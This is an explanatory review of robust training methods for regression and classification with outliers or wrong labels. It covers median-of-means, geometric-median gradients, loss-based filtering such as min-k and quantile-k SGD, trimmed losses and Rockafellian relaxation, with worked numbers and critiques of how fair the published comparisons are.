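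By contrast, their theorem for the median-of-means lasso allows on the order of s · log(ed/s) outliers, where s is the number of inputs that matter and e ≈ 2.72. In this experiment, the limit is about 49 multiplied by an unknown constant, and the largest number of outliers tested was 30.

They chose K and the lasso penalty by cross-validation that tolerates outliers in the held-out data. It takes a median-of-means on each of five held-out parts, then the median of the five results. Without outliers, the chosen K was 1, which makes the method the ordinary lasso, and K grew as they added outliers. At ε = 15%, the clean-majority rule for random outliers allows at most four examples per block, so each gradient step would update 500 coefficients using at most four examples.

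### How many outliers the theory allows

The 2017 version of the paper introduces a "breakdown number", which is stricter than the usual breakdown point. It counts how many outliers a method can take before it loses the error rate it has on clean data, even if the error remains finite. For the min-max estimator, this number is of the order of

n × (squared error rate on clean data)

For linear regression with d inputs and noise of variance 1, the squared error rate is d/n, so the method tolerates about d outliers, however large n is. Beyond that, the squared error is of order ε, the outlier fraction. For example, with 100 inputs and 100,000 examples, about 100 outliers (0.1%) leave the order of the error unchanged. The excess clean loss is around 0.01 at 1% outliers, ten times as large as on clean data, and around 0.1 at 10%. These figures leave out constants.

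The earlier guarantees for absolute error and Huber loss had no such floor, but they required label errors that don't depend on the inputs. Here outliers can be arbitrary, and the inputs can be corrupted too, so some floor is unavoidable.

The constants in the theorem are very large. Even in the best case, it allows at most one outlier in 768 examples. Its bound on the failure probability, 4 · exp(−7K/9216), drops below 1 only when the number of blocks K exceeds about 1,800. Each block must contain at least 96 examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for datasets smaller than about 175,000 examples. The simulations suggest that the method works at much smaller sizes, so the theorem is useful for predicting how the tolerance scales, but not for estimating its value.

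### Medians of gradients

Another approach is to take the median of gradients instead of losses. A gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and there are several ways to define the median of vectors. The simplest is to take the median of each entry separately, but this can fail badly even without outliers. If three block gradients are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the entry-by-entry median is (0, 0, 0), so training stops. Their mean is (1, 1, 1), and so is their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the given vectors.

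*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* uses the geometric median to train on many computers when some of them may send arbitrary gradients.

The central computer in this 2017 paper divides the gradients it receives into k groups, averages each group, and updates the model with the geometric median of the k averages. The method tolerates faults in up to slightly less than half of the computers. With q faulty computers, the error bound is of order √(dq/n), or √(d/n) if there are none. Ten faulty computers make the bound about three times as large as with none, though the paper notes that the factor of √q may not be necessary.

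The more outliers there are, the more groups median-of-means needs. For heavy-tailed data, Ioannou, Pydi and Loh (2023), in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method*, use the geometric median of group averages, with a number of groups that depends only on the allowed failure probability. A 1% failure probability gives 17 groups at any sample size, so nine outliers in different groups could corrupt a majority. For data with a constant fraction of outliers, they use a different estimator.

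The other obstacle is computation. Acharya and colleagues point out that the geometric median of gradients has the best possible breakdown point, one half, but that computing it at every step is impractical for networks with millions of parameters. Their faster version computes it only for the small set of parameters whose gradients are largest across the batch. It stores the gradients of the remaining parameters and adds them back in later steps, so those parameters still get updated.

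*Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* (2026) uses the medoid, the sampled gradient closest overall to the others. The medoid has finite variance even when the individual gradients do not, and adding clipping gives the best possible convergence rate. The analysis assumes symmetric noise, so it doesn't cover outliers that all shift the gradient in the same direction.

### Versions for neural networks

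*DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) applies the min-max algorithm to neural networks. It trains two networks with the same architecture. Each iteration draws a random batch of 15% of the data, splits it into blocks and finds the block with the median difference in loss between the networks. The first network takes a gradient step on that block. The algorithm then finds the median block again, using the updated first network, and the second network takes a step on the new block. Training stops when a step changes the parameters by 0.01 or less, or after 20,000 iterations. The loss is squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification. Huang and Lederer report lower errors than with squared, absolute or Huber loss, but they used test error to choose the number of blocks.

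*Regroup Median Loss for Combating Label Noise* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies median-of-means to one example at a time to handle wrong labels in classification. For each training example, it draws other examples with the same observed label, splits them into an even number of groups and averages the loss in each group. It then replaces the example's loss with the median of that loss and the group averages. Suppose two groups have average losses of 0.3 and 0.5. An example with a loss of 0.4 keeps it, while one with a loss of 4, probably mislabelled, gets 0.5. The gradient of a median is the gradient of the middle value, so the second example contributes nothing to the gradient step.

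The drawn examples can be mislabelled too, so the method draws those with a small loss ℓ more often, with probability proportional to exp(−ℓ(ℓ + 1)). An example with a loss of 0.1 is then about 150,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 3, compared with 18 times under the simpler exp(−ℓ). Li and colleagues report gains of about 6% on CIFAR-100 with artificial label noise.

The robustness proof treats the drawn examples as coming from the correctly labelled members of the class. This is plausible only while the network gives wrong labels a higher loss than right ones, which stops being true once it has memorised the wrong labels. Most of the protection comes from selecting examples by loss, since the median only handles the wrong labels that remain after selection.

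## How does training work when high-loss samples are dropped or down-weighted?

Selecting examples by loss can protect training without medians. The simplest rule is to train only on the examples with low losses. A softer rule is to multiply each example's loss by a weight u between 0 and 1 that falls as the loss rises. Both rules amount to training with a robust loss.

### Why weighting equals a robust loss

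Let f be an example's ordinary loss, and replace it with ψ(f), where the function ψ, called a robust kernel, flattens large losses. The slope of ψ starts at 1, so small losses stay almost unchanged, and then falls toward 0. Because such a curve bends downward, it lies below all of its tangent lines. Each tangent has the form

u · f + A(u)

where u is its slope and A(u) is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. At any given f, the lowest tangent is the one that touches the curve there, so

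ψ(f) = min over u of [u · f + A(u)]

and the best u is ψ′(f), the slope of the kernel at the current loss. Minimising the robust loss over the model is therefore the same as minimising a weighted ordinary loss over the model and the weights together. A(u) is the price of a low weight. Without it, every weight would go to zero.

Talak and colleagues adapted this duality from a 1996 result by Black and Rangarajan, which is popular in robotics and computer vision. The original puts the weights on squared losses, which suits regression. But classifiers usually train on cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label), and squaring this makes little sense. The adapted version multiplies the weight by whatever loss the model already uses.

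The truncated kernel is min(f, c), with a threshold c. Its price is c(1 − u), and an example gets weight 1 if its loss is below c and 0 if it is above. The Geman–McClure kernel is f/(1 + f/c). Its price is c(1 − √u)², and its weight falls smoothly:

u = 1/(1 + f/c)²

The table uses the loss ½r² with c = 1. The pull is the weight times the residual.

| Residual r | Loss | Truncated weight | Geman–McClure weight | Geman–McClure pull |
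|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

By the same tangent argument, the sample weights can safely be held fixed for a while. The weighted loss plus the penalty for down-weighting is never below the robust loss, and the two are equal at the model where the weights were computed. Any change from that model that lowers the weighted loss over the whole dataset therefore lowers the robust loss by at least as much.

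### Resetting the threshold during training

A fixed c causes trouble early on, because an untrained model has large losses on clean examples too. In the noiseless cubic problem with all coefficients starting at 0, the clean point at x = −3 has a loss of about 6.7. With c = 1, the truncated kernel would ignore it from the start. The adaptive alternation algorithm of Talak and colleagues avoids this by resetting c as the losses change:

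1. Every few rounds, take the current losses and find, by binary search, the c for which the average weight equals a chosen number ζ.
2. Give each example the weight ψ′(f) at its current loss.
3. Take T steps of SGD, or of another gradient method, on the weighted loss, with the weights held fixed.
4. Repeat from the first step.

The reset rule treats each weight as the probability that the example is clean. The weights therefore sum to the expected number of clean examples, and their average should equal the clean share, 1 − ε. This means the user has to guess the clean share instead of a loss threshold. Graduated non-convexity, an older approach from robotics, also changes the shape of the loss during training, but it needs careful tuning.

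Suppose five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 50, and the last one is an outlier, so the true clean share is 80%. With the truncated kernel and a guessed clean share of ζ = 0.8, any c between 0.4 and 50 gives the outlier weight 0. With the Geman–McClure kernel, the four clean weights are all slightly below 1, so the outlier needs a positive weight for the average to reach 0.8. The search gives c ≈ 22 and an outlier weight of 0.09. If the losses are ½r², the outlier's weighted gradient with respect to r then has magnitude 0.9, about the same as that of the worst-fitting clean example. Guessing ζ = 0.7 instead lowers c to 3.5 and the outlier's weight to 0.004, while the clean examples keep weights between 0.81 and 0.95. A smooth kernel thus works better with a guess somewhat below the true clean share.

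The weights go stale if T is large, since they reflect the model as it was up to T steps ago.

For plain SGD, Talak and colleagues prove convergence to near the best clean loss as long as the outliers' extra gradients stay below a bound, in mean square, along the whole path. For the adaptive algorithm with T = 1, only the weighted gradients must stay below the bound, which is an easier condition to meet. But the proof also assumes that no clean example's gradient points against the average clean gradient, and near the solution of a problem with ordinary noise, about half of them do. The theorem also gives no maximum ε, because the researchers found it hard to link convergence to the outlier fraction explicitly.

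### Trimming and retraining

With the truncated kernel, the reset rule keeps the share ζ of examples with the lowest losses. This is close to an earlier method, which Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, built to minimise the trimmed loss. Finding the best subset and the best model jointly is intractable in general, even in linear regression, so they alternate:

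1. Optionally, train a first model on all the data.
2. Keep the share α of examples with the lowest current loss.
3. Train on those examples only, either continuing from the current model or starting again from random parameters.
4. Go back to the second step for a set number of rounds.

Suppose the method fits a single number to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1,000, keeping four of the five values at each step. The first fit is the mean of all five, 204.4. The 1,000 is farthest from it, so the method drops that value and refits to the other four, which gives 5.5. Further steps don't change the fit.

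Neural networks tend to fit clean examples before they fit wrong labels, so the loss separates the two best early in training. Shen and Sanghavi therefore stop the first few rounds early in some experiments. They also prefer to retrain deep networks on each selected subset rather than take a single step, because a few bad examples can distort one step more easily than a full training run.

Their theory covers linear models with wrong labels and clean inputs. It requires α to be below the true clean share, the clean share to be large enough, and every large subset of the inputs to determine the parameters well. Each round then at least halves the error in the parameters, apart from a term for ordinary noise, even if the wrong labels are arbitrary. If the wrong labels are random, the error falls by a larger factor each round as it shrinks, because a better model leaves fewer outliers among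 the kept samples.

The noise term does not vanish as the data grow. Some random labels land close to the true line by chance, so trimming does not remove them, and their number grows in proportion to the dataset. In Shen and Sanghavi's simulations with large noise, the error stopped falling as they added data. The exact trimmed-loss estimator does converge to the truth under standard conditions on clean data, so part of the problem comes from the alternating algorithm.

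Another option is to let a general-purpose solver adjust the weights and the model together. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) formulates trimmed logistic regression this way. Each example gets a weight between 0 and 1, and a number k sets how many examples the fit effectively retains. For a fixed model, the total loss is linear in the weights, so the best weights are 0 or 1, except possibly at the cut-off. In a test with 1% adversarially flipped labels and k at 95% of the data, all the flipped examples ended with weight 0. The other 4% of the total weight removed came from clean examples.

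### Choosing from a few random examples

Ranking the whole dataset by loss takes a lot of computation when each step uses only one example. *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust* (Shah, Wu and Sanghavi, 2020) proposes min-k-loss SGD, which draws k examples at random at each step and updates only on the one with the lowest loss. Setting k = 1 gives plain SGD.

With draws made with replacement from n examples, the probability of choosing the example with the i-th lowest loss is

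((n − i + 1)^k − (n − i)^k) / n^k

One method draws k examples at each SGD step and updates on the one with the lowest loss. If a fraction ε of the data are outliers and every outlier has a higher loss than every clean example, the method picks an outlier only when all k draws are outliers, which has probability ε^k. If the current model fits the outliers better than the clean examples, a single outlier among the k draws is enough, and the probability rises to 1 − (1 − ε)^k. This is worse than plain SGD, which picks an outlier with probability ε.

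| ε | Plain SGD | k = 2, outliers fit worst | k = 5, outliers fit worst | k = 2, outliers fit best | k = 5, outliers fit best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 19% | 41% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 1% | 64% | 92% |

On average, a min-k step follows the gradient of a different loss that gives more weight to low-loss examples. This loss can be non-convex even when there are no outliers. Shah and colleagues prove that without noise or outliers, its only stationary point is the correct one. With outliers, it can have bad local minima.

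Near the correct parameters, where the outliers fit worst, they prove that min-k ends up closer to the truth than plain SGD if ε is small enough and k large enough. The ratio of the two distances is at most

(1 − ε) · L · ε^(k−1) / λ

where L bounds the curvature of each example's loss and λ measures how strongly the average min-k step pulls toward the truth. The factor ε^(k−1) shrinks quickly with k, but λ can shrink too, because min-k rarely picks the clean examples that the model still fits badly. At ε = 10% and k = 5, it picks the worst-fitting clean example about 2,000 times less often than plain SGD does.

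Quantile-k-loss SGD, the filtered SGD that Haddock and colleagues tested on the cubic problem, takes a middle course:

1. Draw k examples at random.
2. Compute their losses and keep the share q with the lowest.
3. Pick one of the kept examples at random and take an ordinary SGD step on it.

Setting q = 1/k gives min-k, and q = 1 gives plain SGD. The method filters examples anew at each step, so an example it rejects early can return later.

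The case for an intermediate q comes from a standard inequality. If a loss is never negative and its curvature is at most L, its gradient satisfies

‖∇f‖² ≤ 2L · f

An example with a loss near zero therefore has a gradient near zero. Min-k keeps selecting these examples, so the parameters barely change. In the cubic problem, training stalled almost immediately when Min-k could select from all 200 points. The same inequality limits the damage from outliers, since an outlier that passes the filter has a low loss and so a small gradient.

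### The convergence theorem for quantile-k

Haddock and colleagues turn this second consequence into a proof that needs no assumption about how the outliers arose. Let s be the number of outliers in the whole dataset. The argument has four steps:

1. The filter keeps qk examples. At most s of them are outliers, so at least qk − s are clean, and a step uses an outlier with probability at most s/(qk).
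2. The filter rejects k − qk examples, and at least k − qk − s of those are clean. The cut-off loss is no higher than the losses of these rejected clean examples, which are small when the model is close to the truth.
3. Any outlier that gets through has a loss below the cut-off. By the inequality above, its gradient is at most a constant times the model's distance from the truth.
4. Steps on clean examples shrink the distance on average. If this outweighs the possible growth from outlier steps, the expected squared distance falls by a constant factor per step and goes to zero.

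These steps require both qk and k − qk to exceed s. They also require all losses to be smooth and non-negative, and the clean losses to be convex and reach zero at the same parameters, so the clean data cannot contain ordinary noise. Haddock and colleagues expect such noise to leave a residual error at worst. Every clean subset of at least qk − s examples must determine the parameters, and its average loss must have enough curvature for the fourth step.

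The first condition rules out min-k if there is even one outlier, because min-k keeps a single example. It also rules out q = 1 − ε, because the filter would then reject only εk examples, which is never more than s. Yet the best results on the cubic problem came from q near 1 − ε. More generally, k has to exceed 2s, so at ε = 10% each step must compute the losses of more than a fifth of the dataset to update on one example. The theorem is more useful when outliers are few in absolute number, because k doesn't have to grow with the dataset.

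The curvature condition is even stricter. In a linear model with d parameters and inputs of equal length, the curvature in the flattest direction cannot exceed L/d. Even at that maximum and with the most favourable q, k must be about 13 times the number of outliers for d = 4 and about 260 times for d = 100, so the theorem covers at most about 8% and 0.4% outliers, respectively. Haddock and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments do not meet the condition. Since the method does well far outside the guarantee, the guarantee is best read as explaining why the filter can work.

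For small k, a second theorem assumes that the probability of picking an outlier is at most π and that the size of the outliers' gradients is bounded. If π is small enough compared with the progress that clean steps make, the error shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches a floor. The bound on that floor decreases as π does and would be zero if the method never picked an outlier.

Haddock and colleagues calculate π for the case where the losses are fully separated, meaning that every clean loss is below every outlier loss. The method can then pick an outlier only if fewer than qk of the k draws are clean. On average a share 1 − ε of the draws is clean, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of falling short. For q < 1 − ε,

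π ≤ exp(−2k(1 − ε − q)²)

The table gives this bound at ε = 20%.

| q | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7% | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.01% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 37% | 1.8% |

The bound is loose for small k. With k = 10 and q = 0.5, the actual probability is about 0.15%, and with q = 0.7 it is about 2.3%. Lowering q makes outliers rarer but also restricts the steps to examples the model already fits well. Raising k avoids this trade-off but requires computing more losses per step.

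### Letting training shift probability between examples

Ordinary training gives each of the N examples the same probability, 1/N. Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, let training change these probabilities for a fee. They minimise

Σ (1/N + u_i) · f_i(w) + (γ/2) · Σ |u_i|

over the model w and the shifts u_i. The shifts must add up to zero, and no probability may become negative. The second term is an ℓ_1 penalty. Moving an amount δ of probability from one example to another changes two of the u_i by δ, so it costs γδ.

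For a fixed model, any probability moved off an example should go to the example with the lowest loss. The move lowers the objective if the difference between the two losses exceeds the penalty γ. The saving and the penalty are both proportional to the probability moved, so if moving some of an example's probability helps, moving all of it helps most. Every example whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by more than γ therefore ends with zero weight.

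For the same five losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 50, with γ = 1, the cut-off is 1.1, so the outlier's probability of 0.2 moves to the first example, raising that example's probability to 0.4. The objective is 0.42, the average of the five losses after capping the last at 1.1. The method is therefore the truncated kernel with a threshold that moves with the lowest loss.

For a classifier, the threshold can be read as a minimum probability for the observed label. The lowest cross-entropy loss is usually close to zero, so γ = 2 removes examples if the model gives their observed label a probability below about 14%, and γ = 0.4 removes them below about 67%.

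The algorithm of Chen and colleagues alternates several epochs of SGD with a reweighting step. To avoid sudden changes, each update can move the weights only part of the way to their new values. In one run on handwritten digits, 9,600 of 48,000 training labels were wrong and the training images were deliberately perturbed. γ was 2, and each update moved the weights halfway. The first update lowered the weights of only 756 mislabelled examples. After 49 updates, 9,286 mislabelled examples (97%) had lost at least three quarters of their weight, as had 1,151 correctly labelled ones (3%).

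A drawback of the ℓ_1 penalty is that all the freed probability goes to the examples with the lowest loss, from which the model learns least. *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* (Royset, Chen and Eckstrand, 2023) uses a squared penalty, (θ/2) · Σ u_i², in the general version of the method. Each remaining example's probability then decreases linearly with its loss. With θ = 10, the outlier in the five-loss example still gets probability 0, but the other four losses get 0.265, 0.255, 0.245 and 0.235.

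Royset and colleagues call the approach optimistic because it chooses the most favourable plausible probabilities, whereas ordinary robust optimisation prepares for the worst. In effect, it subtracts a term from the training loss, which they describe as negative regularisation. Their convergence theory covers the case where errors in the probabilities shrink to zero and θ grows slowly enough as they do. It does not show that the method finds the right model when ε stays fixed.

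### What each method has to be told

All of these methods need some information about the outliers, though not always in the form of ε.

| Method | What the user sets | Link to ε |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive alternation | kernel and average weight ζ | ζ near 1 − ε, lower for smooth kernels |
| Iterative trimmed loss | share α to keep | α below 1 − ε |
| Min-k-loss SGD | number of draws k | none directly; tuned by trial |
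| Quantile-k-loss SGD | draws k and quantile q | q near or below 1 − ε |
| Rockafellian relaxation | penalty γ and size of the weight updates | γ can be computed from an estimate of ε |

Chen and colleagues describe their method as virtually free of settings to tune, but that assumes they have an estimate of ε. They compute γ as the gap between the lowest loss and the loss that a share ε of the examples exceeds. In tests on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, overestimating ε by 5 percentage points lowered accuracy by at most about half a point. Shah and colleagues treat ε as unknown and tune k. Even when no example appears twice in a draw, k would have to exceed the number of outliers to guarantee at least one clean example in every draw.

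When outliers are rare, misjudging the clean share lowers accuracy less, but trimming also helps less. Shen and Sanghavi set α, the fraction of samples kept, 5 points below the true clean share in most of their experiments. On a small set of handwritten digits where 40% of labels were systematically wrong, this gave an accuracy of 85.0%, against 66.7% for plain training. Setting α 15 points too low still gave 79.8%. With 10% wrong labels, plain training reached 92.4%. Setting α 5 points too low gave 92.7%, but 15 points too low gave 90.6%, so discarding that many good examples lowered accuracy more than the wrong labels did.

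## What do side-by-side experiments with plain SGD show?

In side-by-side regression experiments, robust methods usually beat plain SGD and least squares when the data contain outliers. The size of the advantage depends on the design of the experiment. Most of these tests use artificial data, very large errors and plain SGD with a step size that wasn't tuned for the problem, and some give the robust method the exact outlier fraction. In one test, where the corruption only removes information, least squares does about as well as the robust methods.

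### Filtering by loss

Haddock and colleagues ran plain SGD, the quantile filter with q = 1 − ε and min-k on the cubic problem, with 5% and then 10% of the 200 targets corrupted. All three used the same step size, and the filter and min-k ranked all 200 losses at every step. The filter reached a lower clean loss than SGD and got there faster. At 10% outliers, its fitted curve was nearly identical to the true cubic, while the outliers had visibly bent SGD's curve. Min-k stalled almost immediately.

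The filter's contamination curve, described earlier, is nearly flat from 10% to 40% outliers partly because the clean targets in that version contain no noise. Four noiseless points determine a cubic, so 120 clean points give the same answer as 180. Once nearly all the points that pass the filter are clean, the final loss depends mainly on how long training runs. By a rough calculation, the slowest-converging direction still has about 1/70 of its initial error after 10,000 steps, whatever ε is.

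At the higher outlier fractions, the best quantile was slightly above 1 − ε, probably because some outliers are harmless. At ε = 40%, about 6 of the 80 corruptions are smaller than 1, and if the filter keeps exactly 120 points, each harmless outlier it accepts takes the place of a clean point.

With ordinary noise in the targets, the best quantile was again near 1 − ε, and the neighbouring quantiles gave almost the same clean loss. The error in the coefficients was much more sensitive to the quantile. The noise alone contributes ½ · 0.3² = 0.045 to the clean loss, while a fit whose constant term is 0.1 too high, with a slightly lower x² coefficient to compensate, adds only about 0.002. The clean loss can therefore stay nearly flat while the error in the parameters rises.

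The main comparison is by number of steps, which favours the filter because it computes 200 losses to choose each example. Over 10,000 steps that is two million losses, while SGD computes 10,000 gradients. Haddock and colleagues also plotted the results against the number of loss evaluations, at 5% outliers, and gave min-k its intended small samples of 2, 5 or 10 examples. Min-k no longer stalled, so the stall had come from choosing from the whole dataset. On the noiseless cubic, k = 5 did best, and the filter was about level with k = 2 and k = 10. On the noisy cubic, the filter matched the loss of k = 5 and k = 10 and had the lowest error in the coefficients.

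The filter's results, by contrast, vary more when it draws fewer examples. If it draws 20 of the 200 points at ε = 5% and keeps 19, it can reject only one outlier. About 26% of such draws contain two or more outliers, so at least one gets through.

Shah and colleagues compared min-k with SGD more fairly in linear regression. They ran each method until its error stopped falling and measured the error of a moving average of the parameters, which smooths out much of SGD's jitter. They varied the outlier fraction and the spread of one input relative to the others, with and without noise. Min-k with k = 2 ended closer to the true parameters than SGD. In further tests with 10 to 50 inputs, it also beat a version that updates on the example with the median loss. Larger values of k made min-k more robust but slower.

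A short calculation suggests why the minimum beats the median. Suppose that 20% of the examples are outliers and that all of them have higher losses than the clean examples. If each step draws three examples, the one with the lowest loss is an outlier in 0.8% of steps and the one with the median loss in 10.4%. Plain SGD picks an outlier in 20% of steps.

This advantage depends on the starting point. For a simplified problem with one parameter, Shah and colleagues prove that min-k avoids every bad solution from any start if its chance of picking an outlier always stays below

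1/(1 + κ^(3/2))

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature among the examples' losses. In the worst case, the chance of picking an outlier is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With k = 2, the guarantee covers up to 29% outliers at κ = 1 but only 5.7% at κ = 4. With k = 5 and κ = 1, it covers 13%, so drawing more examples makes a bad start more dangerous. In their experiments, min-k did better than SGD from random starts, without any such guarantee.

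### When more than half of the labels are wrong

Pesme and Flammarion tested SGD on the absolute error under much heavier corruption. A quarter of all labels were off by 1,000, another quarter by about 32, and the remaining outliers by a random amount between 1 and 10. The errors did not depend on the inputs, and the results are averages over five runs.

Squared loss was not competitive, because errors of this size act like label noise with a standard deviation of about 500. Absolute error nearly matched an ideal method that discarded the outliers.

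They also compared SGD on the absolute error with AdaCRR, an earlier robust method that alternates between estimating the corruptions by hard thresholding and refitting the model. Their version of AdaCRR needs a full pass over the data for every step, so it took five steps in the time that SGD took 5n. AdaCRR was much slower in every case, especially when some input directions varied far more than others. This difference did not noticeably affect SGD.

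The Huber loss did as well only with a well-chosen threshold. When the threshold was five times too small, training converged slowly, largely because the step size was too small for the weaker gradients. With a tiny threshold τ, the Huber loss is nearly τ times the absolute error, so its gradients are also scaled by about τ. A larger step size would compensate for this, but it would not help if the threshold were too large.

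In a second experiment, they fixed the amount of data and varied ε. They compared absolute error with methods including least squares, AdaCRR, the Huber loss with a good threshold and with one 30 times as large, and Torrent, which repeatedly keeps the examples with small residuals and refits to them. Absolute error did about as well as AdaCRR and the well-tuned Huber loss, while Torrent, least squares and the badly tuned Huber loss did worse. The comparison favors most of the other methods, because the researchers tuned them by grid search, while AdaCRR used default settings and absolute error had nothing comparable to tune.

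Talak and colleagues corrupted up to 90% of the pixels when they trained networks to reconstruct a scene from images. Such data are very redundant. At that level of corruption, a hundred photographs of a million pixels each would still contain ten million correct pixels. By the (1 − ε)² rule for absolute error in linear regression, which is only a rough guide here, the whole set would be about as informative as one million clean pixels. With so much data, 90% corruption is easier to handle than 40% corruption of 200 points.

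### Trimmed means against median-of-means

A trimmed mean drops the k largest and the k smallest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, the trimmed mean of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1,000 is 6. *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (Oliveira and Resende, 2023) replaces median-of-means with this estimator in the min-max method for regression, where the trimming applies to the differences in loss between two models.

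Their theory gives a reason to expect an improvement. If the data have p finite moments, the error due to outliers is of order ε^(1 − 1/p), while the earlier bound for median-of-means stays at √ε for any p above 2. With p = 4 and ε = 1%, these are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. But the constants are very large (the bound starts with a factor of 49,152), and with normally distributed inputs the theorem covers at most about 0.4% outliers. No efficient algorithm computes the estimator exactly, so the experiments use a heuristic that alternates between two models.

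The first experiment copies the identical outliers, with targets of 10,000, that Lecué and Lerasle used against the lasso. The true coefficients are all 1. The ordinary noise is either normal or heavy-tailed, and its most extreme version has no finite mean. Oliveira and Resende compare their method with least squares and median-of-means:

- Least squares did badly with any outliers, and also with heavy-tailed noise and no outliers.
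- Trimmed means usually beat median-of-means when the dataset was moderately large, and the lead grew with more data.
- Trimmed means won at intermediate values of ε, and median-of-means won when ε was very low or high.

The last result probably reflects how they chose the number of blocks. In each setting, they gave median-of-means the number that minimised its prediction error, a choice they call infeasible in practice. With no outliers and light-tailed noise, median-of-means can then use a single block, which makes it ordinary least squares. The trimmed method always drops at least five values from each end, even when there are no outliers.

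The second experiment favours least squares. It has 20 inputs, but in 70% of the examples all of them are zero, a crude imitation of missing data. The adversary may set the inputs of further examples to zero, up to a share ε of the data, and each target changes to match. The altered examples still follow the true model but carry no information about the coefficients. They have no effect on least squares, since an input of zero gives a gradient of zero. In most cases least squares no longer did worse than the robust methods.

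Trimming fails here because informative examples are rare. When an example's inputs are all zero, any two models make the same prediction on it, so the difference between their losses is zero. Only informative examples give non-zero differences, and trimming removes the most extreme values. At ε = 10%, informative examples make up 20% of the data. If half of their differences are positive and half are negative, dropping 10% from each end removes every informative example. At ε = 30%, the adversary can set the inputs of every informative example to zero, so no method can recover the coefficients.

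### How the error changed with ε

The table covers results whose trend with ε is clear from the experiment or the theory.

| Method | Tested by | Task | Highest ε | Was the curve flat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile filter, q near 1 − ε | Haddock and colleagues | cubic without noise | 40% | yes, from 10% to 40% |
| Quantile filter, q near 1 − ε | Haddock and colleagues | linear classifier with hinge loss, flipped labels | 40% | no, the error rose with ε |
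| Min-k, choosing from all 200 points | Haddock and colleagues | cubic | 10% | it stalled at both 5% and 10% |
| SGD on absolute error | Pesme and Flammarion | linear regression, errors unrelated to inputs | above 50% | no, in theory the excess loss grows like 1/(1 − ε)² |
| Least squares | Oliveira and Resende | linear regression, identical extreme outliers | below 50% | no, it did badly with any outliers |

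The only flat curve in the table comes from a problem with noiseless clean data and a filter set according to the true ε. Hinge loss, which is common in classification, is zero for examples the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Several of the methods used information that a practitioner would lack. Haddock and colleagues set q to 1 − ε in their main comparisons, which they call an oracle choice. Their sweeps over q show that guessing too high and guessing too low are not equally harmful. In logistic regression, a quantile below the best one did better than one even slightly above it, since a high quantile lets outliers in. Oliveira and Resende trimmed εn + 5 examples at each end, so their method also used the value of ε.

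Huang and Lederer report lower errors for DeepMoM on tasks that include classifying cancer types, but this comparison has a similar weakness because they used test error to choose the number of blocks. Keeping the best test result from several settings makes any method look better, even if all the settings are equally good. Their results show what DeepMoM can do with the right number of blocks, but not that a user would find that number.

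Plain SGD is often run with a step size that makes it look worse than it needs to. In the cubic problem at ε = 10%, a rough calculation puts its excess clean loss at about 0.5. An exact least-squares fit to the same corrupted data would have about 0.1, and the rest is jitter from the fixed step size. Dividing the step size by ten and running ten times as many steps would cut the jitter to about 0.03, and would still need only a twentieth as many example evaluations as the filter. The filter would remain well ahead, because its excess loss on noisy data can be near 0.001, but most of the gap between the two curves comes from SGD's step size, which users could change.

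The outliers in these tests are also easy to spot. The clean targets of the cubic run from about −3.7 to 2, so deleting every target outside the range from −5 to 3 would remove about 70% of the outliers before training. The outliers with a target of 10,000 are even more obvious. Plain SGD does very badly on such data, but anyone who plotted the targets first could avoid most of the damage. In the comparison with median-loss SGD, Shah and colleagues drew their outliers from a standard normal distribution. Those are harder to filter because many of them look ordinary.

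The sizes of the gains are also hard to compare across papers. Shah et al. and Pesme and Flammarion present their regression results as curves, mostly on logarithmic scales, and describe them in words. A visible gap on such a scale may be a factor of two or of a hundred. The plots are good evidence of how the methods rank, but weaker evidence of how much a user would gain.

### The price on clean data

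A robust method should also do well when there is nothing wrong with the data, and few of these comparisons measure this directly. For loss filtering, standard theory gives the price. Suppose that the noise is normal, there are no outliers, and the method minimises the trimmed loss exactly while discarding a fixed share of the examples. With plenty of data, it needs this many times as much data as least squares for the same accuracy:

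| Share of clean examples discarded | Data needed, compared with least squares |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 2.9 times |
| 40% | 7.8 times |

Discarding the 10% of examples that fit worst requires far more extra data than the 11% that would be needed for a random 10%, because the discarded set changes with the model. If the fitted curve shifts upward, some points far below it are dropped and some points far above it are included again. Both changes weaken the gradient that would move the curve back toward the correct fit.

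Guarding against 40% outliers in a clean dataset therefore wastes most of the data. Under normal noise, absolute error needs 1.57 times as much data as squared error, whatever outlier fraction ε the user guards against. That is less than a filter needs if it discards 10% of clean examples.

This added error may not matter on a large dataset, and it is almost invisible on a plot of clean loss. In the noisy cubic with 200 clean points, least squares has an excess clean loss of about 0.0009, and discarding the worst-fitting 10% of points raises it to about 0.0016. The noise adds another 0.045 to the clean loss in both cases.

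## Do robust losses work for neural network classifiers trained on wrong labels?

Robust losses often raise a classifier's accuracy by 20 points or more when 40% of the training labels are wrong at random. But the contamination curve is close to flat only on easy data such as handwritten digits. On photographs, it bends downward well before half the labels are wrong. The gains also shrink when labeling errors follow a pattern, as human errors do. Part of the gain depends on when training stops.

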